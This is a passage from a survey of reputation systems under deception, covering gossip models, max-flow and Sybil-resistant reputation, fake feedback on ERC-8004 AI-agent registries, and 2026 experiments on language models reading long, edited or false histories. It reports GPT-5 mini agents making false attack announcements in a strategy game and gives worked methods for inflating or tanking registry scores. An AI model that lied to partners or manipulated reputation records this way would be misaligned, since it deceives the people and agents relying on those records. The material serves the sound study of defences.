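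Liars could not invade a population of advisors, even though the same two agents seldom met twice. But when true rumours were rare and false ones spread quickly, advisors could no longer tell which rumours to believe, and liars took over. "Conditional advisors", which passed on only rumours from players that had cooperated with them, kept liars out, but cooperators that relied only on their own experience did not.

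*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) also includes false accusations. In its model, 100 agents each keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. Between games, an agent asks another agent, chosen at random, about a third and adopts the answer. An agent may always report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or report the opposite of what it believes.

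At the start of each run, 80% of agents reported honestly, and 80% cooperated with good partners and refused or punished bad ones. Cooperating took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient between 1 and 5. Punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 4 from the partner. The table shows the number of runs, out of 1,700, in which cooperation was still above 5% after 10,000 generations. In the second column of results, runs started from 90% instead of 80%. In the third, the punished partner lost 6 points instead of 4.

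| Rule for judging others | 80% start | 90% start | Harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | not applicable |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | not applicable |

Even in the best case, cooperation survived in only 7% of runs. Számadó and colleagues explain that agents gain and lose nothing by what they report, so evolution does not favour honesty and the mix of reporting habits drifts at random. When the four habits are equally common, half of all reports about any agent are false, whatever its standing, and gossip carries no information. For cooperation to survive, 1 − 2μ must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's benefit, where μ is the probability that observers assign the wrong reputation. Under the standard payoffs, this means fewer than a quarter of reputations can be wrong.

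Lying may not explain every collapse, since stern judging and simple standing also failed in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where observers sometimes misread actions but nobody lied. A more important limit of Számadó and colleagues' model is that its listeners believe everyone equally. Conditional advisors survive among liars because they choose whom to believe.

The model is also optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out any reward for lying, such as the customers a seller wins by praising itself. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) use a simple game-theoretic model to show that the spread of cooperation can itself favour deceivers, because a cheat that misrepresents its past can exploit partners who cooperate only with cooperators.

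Számadó and colleagues name three conditions under which honest reporting could evolve: reporter and listener share an interest, lying carries a suitable penalty, or listeners can check reports. They doubt that checking would be enough, because somebody would then have to check the checkers. A listener can partly avoid this regress by starting from what it knows first-hand, as conditional advisors do.

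### Colluders in a file-sharing network

Feldman and colleagues turned this principle into a formula in 2004, in the peer-to-peer simulations described earlier. They modelled file sharing as a "generalised prisoner's dilemma", which allows the two sides of a trade to have different payoffs and even different choices. The game has to meet these conditions:

- The two players together get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.
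- They also get more from it than when one exploits the other.
- Whoever makes the choice never does worse by defecting, and sometimes does better.

In their version only the server chooses, and it always does better to ignore a request.

A reciprocating peer compares another peer's ratio of services provided to services consumed with its own. If g is this ratio, g(i)/g(j) determines how likely peer j is to serve peer i. The comparison keeps reciprocating peers from rejecting one another when all of them have consumed more than they provided.

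Shared history solved the problem of large populations, but it also let peers lie. In the collusion experiments, a third of the peers were defectors, and whenever two of them met, each claimed that the other had provided 100 services. One such claim makes a peer that has received 20 services and provided none appear to have provided five times as much as it received. Reciprocators that added up everyone's claims served the colluders, and cooperation failed at every population size.

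### Max-flow reputation

The remedy is to stop calculating one reputation that holds for everybody. Each peer instead works out how much service has reached it, directly or through others, from the peer it is judging. It treats the shared history as a network of pipes. If H has served E four times, a pipe of capacity 4 runs from H to E. The maximum flow, or max-flow, from one peer to another is the largest amount that can pass through the network without exceeding the capacity of any pipe. Peer j's reputation in the eyes of peer i is

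max-flow from j to i ÷ max-flow from i to j, up to a maximum of 1

As an example, suppose E has to decide whether to serve P, which it has never met. Both have dealt with H.

| Provider | Receiver | Services |
|---|---|---|
| P | H | 2 |
| H | E | 4 |
| E | H | 3 |
| H | P | 5 |

The flow from P to E runs through H, and the pipe from P to H limits it to 2. In the other direction, the pipe from E to H limits the flow to 3. P's reputation with E is therefore 2/3.

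Suppose P's accomplice Y falsely claims that P has served it 100 times. This adds a large pipe from P to Y, but Y has never served anybody else, so nothing flows on to E and P's reputation stays at 2/3. If H makes the same false claim, the flow from P to E rises only to 4, because H has served E only four times. The effect of a report is thus limited by how much its author has served the reader. H's lie does raise P's reputation to 1, but H first had to serve E four times.

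In the simulations, the colluders had served nobody outside their own group, so the max-flow from any of them to a reciprocator was zero and reciprocators turned them away. Despite the collusion, cooperation reached high levels in larger populations than private history could support. An exact max-flow calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of peers, so Feldman and colleagues used a faster version that sometimes finds no flow where one exists. As a result, cooperation still declined as the population grew.

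False accusations are harder to rule out. A peer can deny having received a service, which lowers the provider's reputation, or claim to have provided one when it didn't. Either lie contradicts the other party's report. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a peer reading the records believes whichever party is closer to it in the network, and ignores the disputed service if both are equally close. A liar can therefore still damage a peer that is farther from the reader than the liar is. The number of services the liar has itself provided and received limits the damage, so it must take part in many services to mount a serious attack.

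They also consider a "mole", a peer that provides real service and then vouches for colluders, as H does for P. They expect moles to give up, since the mole does all the work and the others get the benefit. This reasoning assumes that the mole and its friends are different parties. Suppose one operator runs H and ten other names. H loses 4 points by serving E four files. It can then vouch for each of the ten names up to a flow of 4, and each name can take at least four files from E before its reputation drops below 1. At 7 points each, those forty files are worth 280 points. Max-flow limits what any single name can gain from a lie, but it doesn't limit the total unless the reader also deducts what other names have already used.

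### Strangers and traitors

A peer with a new name has no flow to or from anyone, so peers also need a rule for strangers. Feldman and colleagues reject any fixed probability of helping strangers, because it is too generous when most of them are cheats with new names and too harsh when most are real newcomers. Their adaptive policy helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have recently provided divided by the number they have consumed.

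Each peer stores only this ratio and treats it as if it summarized the last ten services. If the ratio starts at five services provided and five consumed, one stranger taking a file lowers it from 1 to 0.83. After five takers in a row it is 0.45, and it recovers when strangers start providing services.

In the tests, defectors changed their names after every transaction. Peers that always served strangers established no cooperation. With shared history, the adaptive policy performed as well as refusing all strangers, until turnover reached about 10% of the population per round. It did much better than refusal when history was private, where somebody has to make the first generous move. But honest newcomers still suffer for what earlier strangers did, much as they do under Friedman and Resnick's system of dues.

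Genuine praise can mislead readers too, once the agent that earned it changes its behaviour or someone steals its name. In a run of 2,000 rounds with permanent history, cooperation thrived until a peer with a good record began defecting after about 600 rounds. Its high score led others to copy it, and cooperation collapsed. When peers counted only recent history, they soon noticed such traitors and cooperation stayed high.

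On ERC-8004, each AI agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and feedback is attached to the agent's number. A cheat can therefore buy a good record that someone else earned instead of stealing a name.

### Reputation functions and Sybil identities

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party runs and presents as independent. They make collusion easy because the operator needs no accomplices. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) is the classic reference on which reputation functions can withstand them. Cheng and Friedman call a function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports and not on who the agents are. According to Traupman's summary, their central result is that every symmetric function is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, at least in theory.

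Suppose a cheat creates one false identity for every agent in the market and has these identities repeat, among themselves, every report the real agents have made about one another. The record now contains two identical networks. A symmetric function gives matching agents in the two networks the same score, so the cheat's copy of the most trusted agent scores as high as the original. This would be cheap on today's registries. Xiong and colleagues counted 122,798 feedback records on Base. At the median fee, duplicating all of them would cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the false agents.

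The theorem doesn't apply to a reputation function that treats some agent specially. Max-flow treats the reader specially, because it measures each agent's reputation by the flow from that agent to the reader. Any flow from a cheat's group of identities to the reader must pass through services that outsiders say they received from the group. New identities add pipes inside the group but none across its border, so none of them can have a larger flow than the group's real services allow. But this only works if the reader has real dealings of its own. A buyer that has just joined the market has no pipes leading to it and can't distinguish the real network from the copy. It needs a starting point from someone else, such as a few trusted reviewers that its operator has chosen.

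Sybil identities also defeat the simplest defence against false accusations, which is to punish an agent only after K different accounts have accused it. If extra accounts are free, an attacker can produce K accusers as easily as one. With a small fee per accusation, a large enough K would make framing expensive, but a large K would also protect real cheats, because their victims are separate agents that each complain once.

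This trade-off turns out badly on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. To make framing an agent cost more than that, a market would have to require about 260 accusers at 0.27 cents each. A real cheat could then defect 260 times before anybody punished it. Under the standard payoffs, cheating in every round would leave an agent worse off only if it expected to live for about 375 rounds or more.

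Robust averages have the same problem. One extreme rating can move a mean as far as the scale allows. A median holds as long as fewer than half of the ratings are false, but an operator that can create accounts at will can supply more than half.

### Receipts that both parties sign

A registry can require evidence that the accuser and the accused have dealt with each other, instead of counting accusers. For example, the buyer and the seller of a translation could both sign a statement with the price, the deadline and a digital fingerprint of the document before the job starts, much as computers sign their messages in PeerReview. If the registry accepts accusations only with such a statement attached, a forger has to trade with each agent it wants to frame.

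This lowers f without removing the risk. If one partner in a hundred lies about an honest agent and no one else can accuse it, f is 0.01. Half of all honest agents then have a false mark after 69 rounds instead of 14. The statement proves only that both parties agreed to a trade, not what happened next.

A second receipt, signed on delivery, would help with that, but a buyer that has the translation and doesn't intend to pay has good reason not to sign. When the second receipt is missing, readers can't tell whether the seller never delivered or the buyer refused to sign. If they blame both parties, any malicious partner can damage an honest agent by refusing to sign, and if they blame neither, a cheat can avoid blame by never signing.

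Refusing to sign the first statement does much less harm, because the other party can leave the deal before risking anything. Markets can therefore collect as many signatures as possible in advance. They can also have a third party hold the payment and the file until both have arrived, so that a record of delivery no longer depends on the buyer's signature.

Against false praise, receipts accomplish very little. Two accounts with the same owner can sign any number of statements for each other.

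### Audits

Somebody has to look at the work to decide whether a translation was good or an accusation was true. Checking every report would take a lot of work, but random audits can deter forgers if a false report carries a large enough penalty. Each reporter could leave a deposit and lose it if an audit finds the report false. A liar then loses on average if the chance of an audit times the deposit exceeds the gain from lying. If auditors check one report in ten, any deposit above 10 points deters a forger that would gain 1 point by framing a competitor. The penalty has to be a deposit because a forger can escape a bad reputation by reporting under a new name.

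Honest reporters would also have to deposit the 10 points. If auditors wrongly reject 5% of the true reports they check, a truthful reporter loses an average of 0.05 points per report. Even small losses might discourage reporting. The students in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment stopped making most of their reports when each one took one point from payoffs of 5 to 30. Deposits could therefore reduce true complaints as well as lies.

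Auditors may also take bribes or belong to the cheat, which is the regress that Számadó and colleagues warned about. ERC-8004 provides for checks that rely less on an auditor's honesty. Its Validation Registry is meant to store verdicts from validators, some of whom would rerun a task with their own money at stake. Others would supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, or a certificate from secure hardware that ran the program. Such a proof shows that the right computation took place, but not that the client should be satisfied with the result.

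So far these audits have mostly not been put into practice. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the three main blockchains by 13 May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because it did not yet hold meaningful data.

### What the registries for AI agents contain

The ERC-8004 registry was not meant to deal with forgery on its own. Its announcement, *ERC-8004*, leaves application-specific logic to software outside the blockchain. The specification warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and the built-in averaging function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include. As in max-flow, each reader decides whom to believe. But readers need some way to pick reviewers, and according to Xiong and colleagues, the systems meant to rate reviewers do not exist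 yet.

A single rating can move an agent's mean rating to almost any value, because the contract accepts ratings up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one new rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the mean to t. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 stops that attack but not slower ones. Across the three blockchains, between 68% and 88% of agents rated on such a scale could be lifted above 90 with at most five perfect scores, and the median agent needed only one.

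Accusations are even more powerful when most scores are high. If an agent has four ratings that average 95, a single 0 lowers its average to 76, and it then needs seven perfect ratings to get back to 90. An honest reviewer can cause similar damage by accident, because the registry doesn't fix a scale. On Ethereum, some clients using the tag "review" rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a satisfied client's 4 can look like a severe complaint.

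To find out how much of the feedback is coordinated, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
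| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, even a median would be useless for most agents, since nearly all the feedback comes from flagged accounts.

Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because customers of one exchange may all receive their first money from the same account. The method could therefore flag unrelated people. It could also miss a careful forger who funds each wallet separately. The behaviour of the largest groups does support the suspicion. Their accounts worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

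The measurements are weaker evidence of whether the forgers mostly praise or accuse. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores may not reflect attacks, because most ratings on BNB Smart Chain lie between 70 and 80 and look automated, so they would lower the score of any agent with better reviews. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

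Whatever the motive, the scores are of little use to a buyer. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one chain do not correlate significantly with scores on another. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the type of transfer that agents there use to pay for services in digital dollars. *AgentValve* points out that a buyer that bases its payments directly on such a score could lose any amount, because the protocol does not limit how much money a buyer can risk on a score.

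Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require each rating to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. They also recommend fixing a scale for each tag, using medians or trimmed averages, and limiting the influence of each reviewer and each group of reviewers with common funding. They want influencing a score to cost more when more money depends on it, for instance by weighting ratings by the amount paid.

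Requiring payments, like requiring signed receipts, would stop strangers from accusing agents they never hired. It would do less to prevent false praise, because an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet, collect the rating and get the money back, losing only the transaction fees. To make large amounts of false praise expensive, the registry would have to keep part of every payment, which would also cost honest traders money. With a 2% charge, faking the $16.74 that the average agent on Base had received would cost about 33 cents, over a hundred times the present fee for a rating.

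## Language models given long, edited or misleading records

Fees, receipts and audits limit what gets into a record, but the record's effect also depends on the agents that read it. In 2026, several research groups lengthened the records in language models' prompts, deleted parts of them, or showed models a reputation for their partner that didn't match the partner's behaviour. Most of these experiments pair the same agents repeatedly, so they are better evidence of how models read a record than of how a market of strangers would fare.

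### Longer histories

In theory, a longer history should do no harm, because an agent can ignore entries it doesn't need, as tit-for-tat does by using only the latest round. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. Copies of one model played each other in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a public goods game or a trust game, the same four types of game that Tewolde and colleagues used.

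The copies kept the same partners for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues instructed them to aim for long-run reward and told them the chance of another round was 99%. Such a high chance gives agents a strong reason to cooperate, so weak incentives can't explain a decline in cooperation. The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the combinations.

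| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 4% | 90% | 83% | 71% | 63% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 0% | 51% | 45% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
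| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 98% |

Models usually cooperated far more with a short history than with none, but a long history often lowered cooperation again. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw 80. Most of that drop appeared with a history of only five rounds.

Liu and colleagues call this pattern the memory curse and find it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The effect is mild in some of the 18, such as the trust game with Mistral-7B, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% as the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one past round, and only GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed.

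Results also varied a lot between runs. Over three runs of the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation with a standard deviation of 47 points, which means it cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two.

One possible cause is that a long history still shows old defections. Suppose two otherwise cooperative agents each defect by accident once in 100 rounds, and each punishes any defection it can see. A two-round history of both players' moves has no accidental defections 96% of the time, but an 80-round history has none only 20% of the time. With a short history, agents stop punishing a defection once it drops off the record, much as they do when marks expire.

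Liu and colleagues put more weight on a change in how the models reason. They counted words in 378,000 written reasoning traces and found that, as the history grew, words about trust and sustained cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. They also compared words about the long-term future with words about following past moves and avoiding risk. With 80 visible rounds, this forward-looking ratio averaged 0.50 in the ten combinations that kept cooperating and 0.34 in the others. But word counts can't show whether the reasoning changed before cooperation broke down, because a model stuck in mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

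To test the cause directly, Liu and colleagues further trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does, which would make it easy to exploit.

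Written reasoning often made the decline worse. The most extreme case was the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 7% when it reasoned first. Reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B earned about half of the possible gain from cooperation when it reasoned first, but no more than the payoff for mutual defection when it gave only its decision.

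### Invented entries in a long history

The experiment in *The Memory Curse* closest to forgery replaced real rounds with invented ones. In the trust game, the prompt still showed 80 rounds, but up to 78 of them now showed both players cooperating, and only the most recent rounds were real. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, but less when more of the real history remained. The content of the history, not just its length, therefore drives much of the decline in cooperation.

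This result also suggests that models act on a record largely as if it were true, since they responded to invented entries that credited them with cooperative moves they had never made. A cheat might benefit in the same way by using false praise to push its real entries out of view. But in this experiment the false history helped both players by nudging them towards cooperation, and Liu and colleagues did not use it to hide a partner that kept cheating.

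It is less clear whether long records also hurt cooperation among strangers. Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of two records doesn't answer this, because the longer one added other agents' histories instead of more rounds.

### Deleting an opponent's defections

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) edited the history partway through a game. Four models (GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash) each played 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19, against a program that always defected. At round 14, the software either left the history unchanged, deleted the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds.

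| Change at round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 |
| Only the last three rounds shown | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 |
| Only the last seven rounds shown | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 |

Deleting the defections from the record had no visible effect on cooperation, which fell by 5.06 percentage points with the deletion and by 5.36 points without it. The difference is about one of the 288 decisions that the models made in each condition after round 14.

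Cooperation declined just as much in the control group, which kept its history intact, so erasing the evidence did not deepen the collapse. Monoli and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that it did, arguing that the models were by then anchored to a pattern of defection.

Splitting the results shows how noisy they are. In the half of the runs where the prompt included the history, cooperation fell by 4.17 points with deletion and 10.02 without, as if deletion had helped. In the other half, the prompt contained no history to delete, yet cooperation fell by 5.95 points in the deletion group and only 0.69 in the control group. A gap of more than five points can evidently arise by chance in this experiment.

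Much of the decline also comes from round 0, when all the models that could see the history cooperated, before they had met a defection. Almost none cooperated in round 1. Including round 0 raises their average cooperation rate for the first 14 rounds from about 10% to 17%. Without it, their rate after round 14 was only about one percentage point lower than before.

The result is even harder to interpret because the opponent kept defecting after the edit. The models soon had new evidence against it, and only six rounds remained. Defecting against such an opponent earns 1 point instead of 0, so a model that continued to defect may have been right to do so.

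The models may still have anchored on their earlier conclusions. In some runs, they wrote a reflection each round, and these reflections stayed in the prompt after the software had edited the history, so a model could still read its earlier conclusion that the opponent was hostile. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points in runs with reflections and by 2.65 in runs without them. But cooperation also fell by 7.84 points in the control group's runs with reflections, so the difference doesn't show that the reflections blocked the effect of deletion.

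A fairer test would let the opponent start cooperating after the edit and compare how quickly models responded when the entries were deleted and when they were kept. It still wouldn't show what deletion does in a market, where a cheat deletes entries from its own record before a stranger reads it. Monoli and colleagues instead edited the memory of an agent that had already suffered the defections.

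### A reputation that contradicts behaviour

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, told models that their partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown, then let them find out how the partner played over 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection earned each 3, while a lone defector earned 7 and its partner 2.

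The other player was in fact a program that followed one of two rules. The generous rule always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and also after some defections. The extortionate rule cooperated just often enough to keep its partner cooperating, while taking the larger share of the points. The program also displayed a face whose expression changed with the outcome, but for most models the expression mattered less than reputation or behaviour.

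A reputation that conflicts with a partner's behaviour resembles a forged record. A generous partner described as competitive is like the victim of a false accusation, and an extortionate partner described as cooperative is like a cheat who has been falsely praised. The match is imperfect because de Melo and colleagues presented the reputation as a questionnaire result, not a list of past actions.

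The partner's behaviour had the largest effect on cooperation. Three newer models that reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation made much less difference, with 62% cooperation when it was good and 42% when it was bad. Among three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation also depended strongly on behaviour, while GPT-4o's depended almost as much on reputation.

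A falsely good reputation did little to help an extortionate partner against the newer models. All three played roughly tit-for-tat with it, as they did when they had no information about the partner.

Bad reputations lasted longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to defect at first against a generous partner with a bad reputation, but quickly switched to cooperation. GPT-5.2 was more cautious. The next table shows how much the original reputation still mattered in the last round, after 19 rounds of contrary evidence. It gives the share of runs in which each model cooperated with a generous partner in that round, combining the results for all facial expressions.

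| Model | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both Claude models had discarded the false reputation completely, but GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash had not. GPT-5.2 defected in every last round because it could no longer be punished, so its choices there can't show whether reputation influenced it. However, its stated expectations did vary with reputation. It put the chance that a generous partner would cooperate in the last round at about 0.70 if the partner had a good reputation and 0.25 if it had a bad one.

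A bad reputation may partly sustain itself. If a model starts by defecting, its partner will sometimes defect in return, even under the generous rule, and this seems to confirm the warning.

GPT-4o treated partners with a good reputation the same as those with none, but a bad reputation cut its last-round cooperation by about 80 points. The newer models also played similarly against generous partners with a good or unknown reputation, and were more guarded against those with a bad one. For these models, a false accusation would therefore reduce cooperation more than false praise would increase it.

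Some smaller models were more rigid. De Melo and colleagues ran the same experiment on six models with downloadable weights, five times per condition. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cooperated little with a partner that had a bad reputation, even when the partner played generously. Llama 4 and Kimi-VL showed little consistent response to reputation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most adaptable model, needed only a brief trial to correct a false reputation, but it could still do damage in a market where agents meet only once. If every new partner opens by defecting against an honest agent with a false bad mark, that agent suffers each time, and no partner interacts with it long enough to learn that the mark is wrong.

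### A record of who told the truth

Agents can also lie about what they plan to do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 copies of GPT-5 mini build industry and armies for up to 40 turns. They can attack their neighbours in a network to seize productive capacity. Industry and armies use up a shared stock, the biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt also includes the false claim that green industry can restore the biosphere, when it only slows the loss.

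Each turn, the agents announce whom they will attack next, if anyone. The researchers count an announcement as a lie if the next action doesn't match it. In some runs, they tell the agents in the prompt that lying is allowed. In some runs, each agent also sees a summary of how often its neighbours' past announcements were true. The software compiles this summary, so no agent can forge it.

The share of announcements that turned out false rose from 44% without permission to lie to 65% with it. These rates probably overstate deliberate deception, because they include announcements by agents that changed their minds after seeing new information. The 21-point rise is better evidence that the agents sometimes meant to mislead. Most false announcements were threats that the agent didn't carry out or carried out against a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4%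 to 2% of cases.

The truthfulness record left the overall rate of lying about the same, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer, and more of the biosphere survived.

| Prompt permits lying | Truthfulness record | Biosphere left at the end | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

Permission to lie increased false announcements and also left more of the biosphere intact, so honesty can't explain these gains. The record may have worked by helping agents decide which threats to take seriously, but the results do not isolate that mechanism. The evidence is also limited, because the roughly 18,700 announcements that Bhandary and colleagues analysed, at up to 800 per run, probably came from only a few dozen runs.

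The weak effect on lying fits the agents' incentives. An empty threat may keep a neighbour from attacking, and the only penalty is that neighbours may believe the next threat less. A truthfulness record would probably need a heavier penalty, such as losing later partners' cooperation, to make agents more honest.

### Sensitivity to wording and layout

Each of these experiments describes the game in particular words, and models can react strongly to details that seem irrelevant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. All three versions had the same meaning, and the researchers ran each one 30 times.

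Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. No single correction for layout would therefore work across models, and a result that holds across layouts for one model may not hold for another.

The 76-point change came from reformatting the description of the agent, not the history of play. Ye and colleagues treat how a prompt presents memory as a separate choice that researchers should vary. Their result gives good reason to test whether turning the same record from a table into prose would change cooperation as much, though it doesn't prove that it would.

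That caution applies unevenly to the other experiments. The decline with longer histories appeared in several models and games, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it, although different wording could change the exact rates. De Melo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and other models with one cover story, in which players invest in a green or a blue project. GPT-5.2's weak trust in partners with false bad reputations might change if the game were described differently.

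### Missing tests of false accusations

No published experiment with language models appears to have tested the most worrying case for an open registry, in which an agent plants false accusations against a rival in a record that many others read. Liu and colleagues invented only favourable entries. De Melo and colleagues supplied the false reputations themselves, and no rival gained from them. Bhandary and colleagues' agents lied about their own plans. Zhu and colleagues tested a constant defector, but it posted nothing to the public log.

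*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer, because it deals with agents that file false reports about others. In its system, RepVote, the weight of a report depends on how often the reporter has been right:

reliability = (2 + reports confirmed) / (3 + reports checked)

A newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the accused's suspicion score, and a check happens only when that score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, three newcomers' reports would trigger a check. The check raises or lowers the reliability of everyone who reported, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

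An accusation in this system leads to a check instead of immediate punishment, which protects honest agents better than counting accusers does. But a liar can keep some influence by mixing in true reports. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reliability settles near 1/3, half that of a newcomer. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* therefore makes a false report lower reliability several times as much as a true one raises it. In its theoretical analysis, an agent that keeps mixing true and false reports then loses reliability over time, whatever the mix.

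Both versions need someone who can establish the truth. They also need to prevent agents from changing names easily, because a discredited reporter could otherwise register again and return to 2/3. RepVote also moves the decision from the agents to a verifier, so it doesn't show what language models do when they have to judge an accusation themselves.

Researchers could test this with a few changes to Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. One agent in a mixed group could add false defections to other agents' records and gain points when those agents' partners turned to it instead. Researchers could then vary the number of false entries, the number of apparent accusers, and whether the models reading the records can see the accusers' own records. Other runs with the same number of true accusations would show whether the models distinguish true accusations from false ones.

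Existing results suggest that language models often wouldn't cooperate with an agent whose record contains a forged defection. Tewolde and colleagues' models usually punished recent defectors, and a forged entry in the same format would look no different from a real one. The harm would also depend on how well the models treat agents with clean records, because a false accusation does little harm to an agent that others rarely cooperate with anyway. A test of forged records would therefore have to start with a group that already cooperates, such as those that Zhu and colleagues' public log produced.

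Zhu and colleagues favour written messages because they can carry context that a numerical rating leaves out. Unlike a table of past actions, however, a log of such messages lets a liar invent details or a motive, and readers may find that story more convincing than a rating alone. Comparing written accusations with one-digit accusations would show whether the format that most improved cooperation among honest reporters is also the easiest to abuse.
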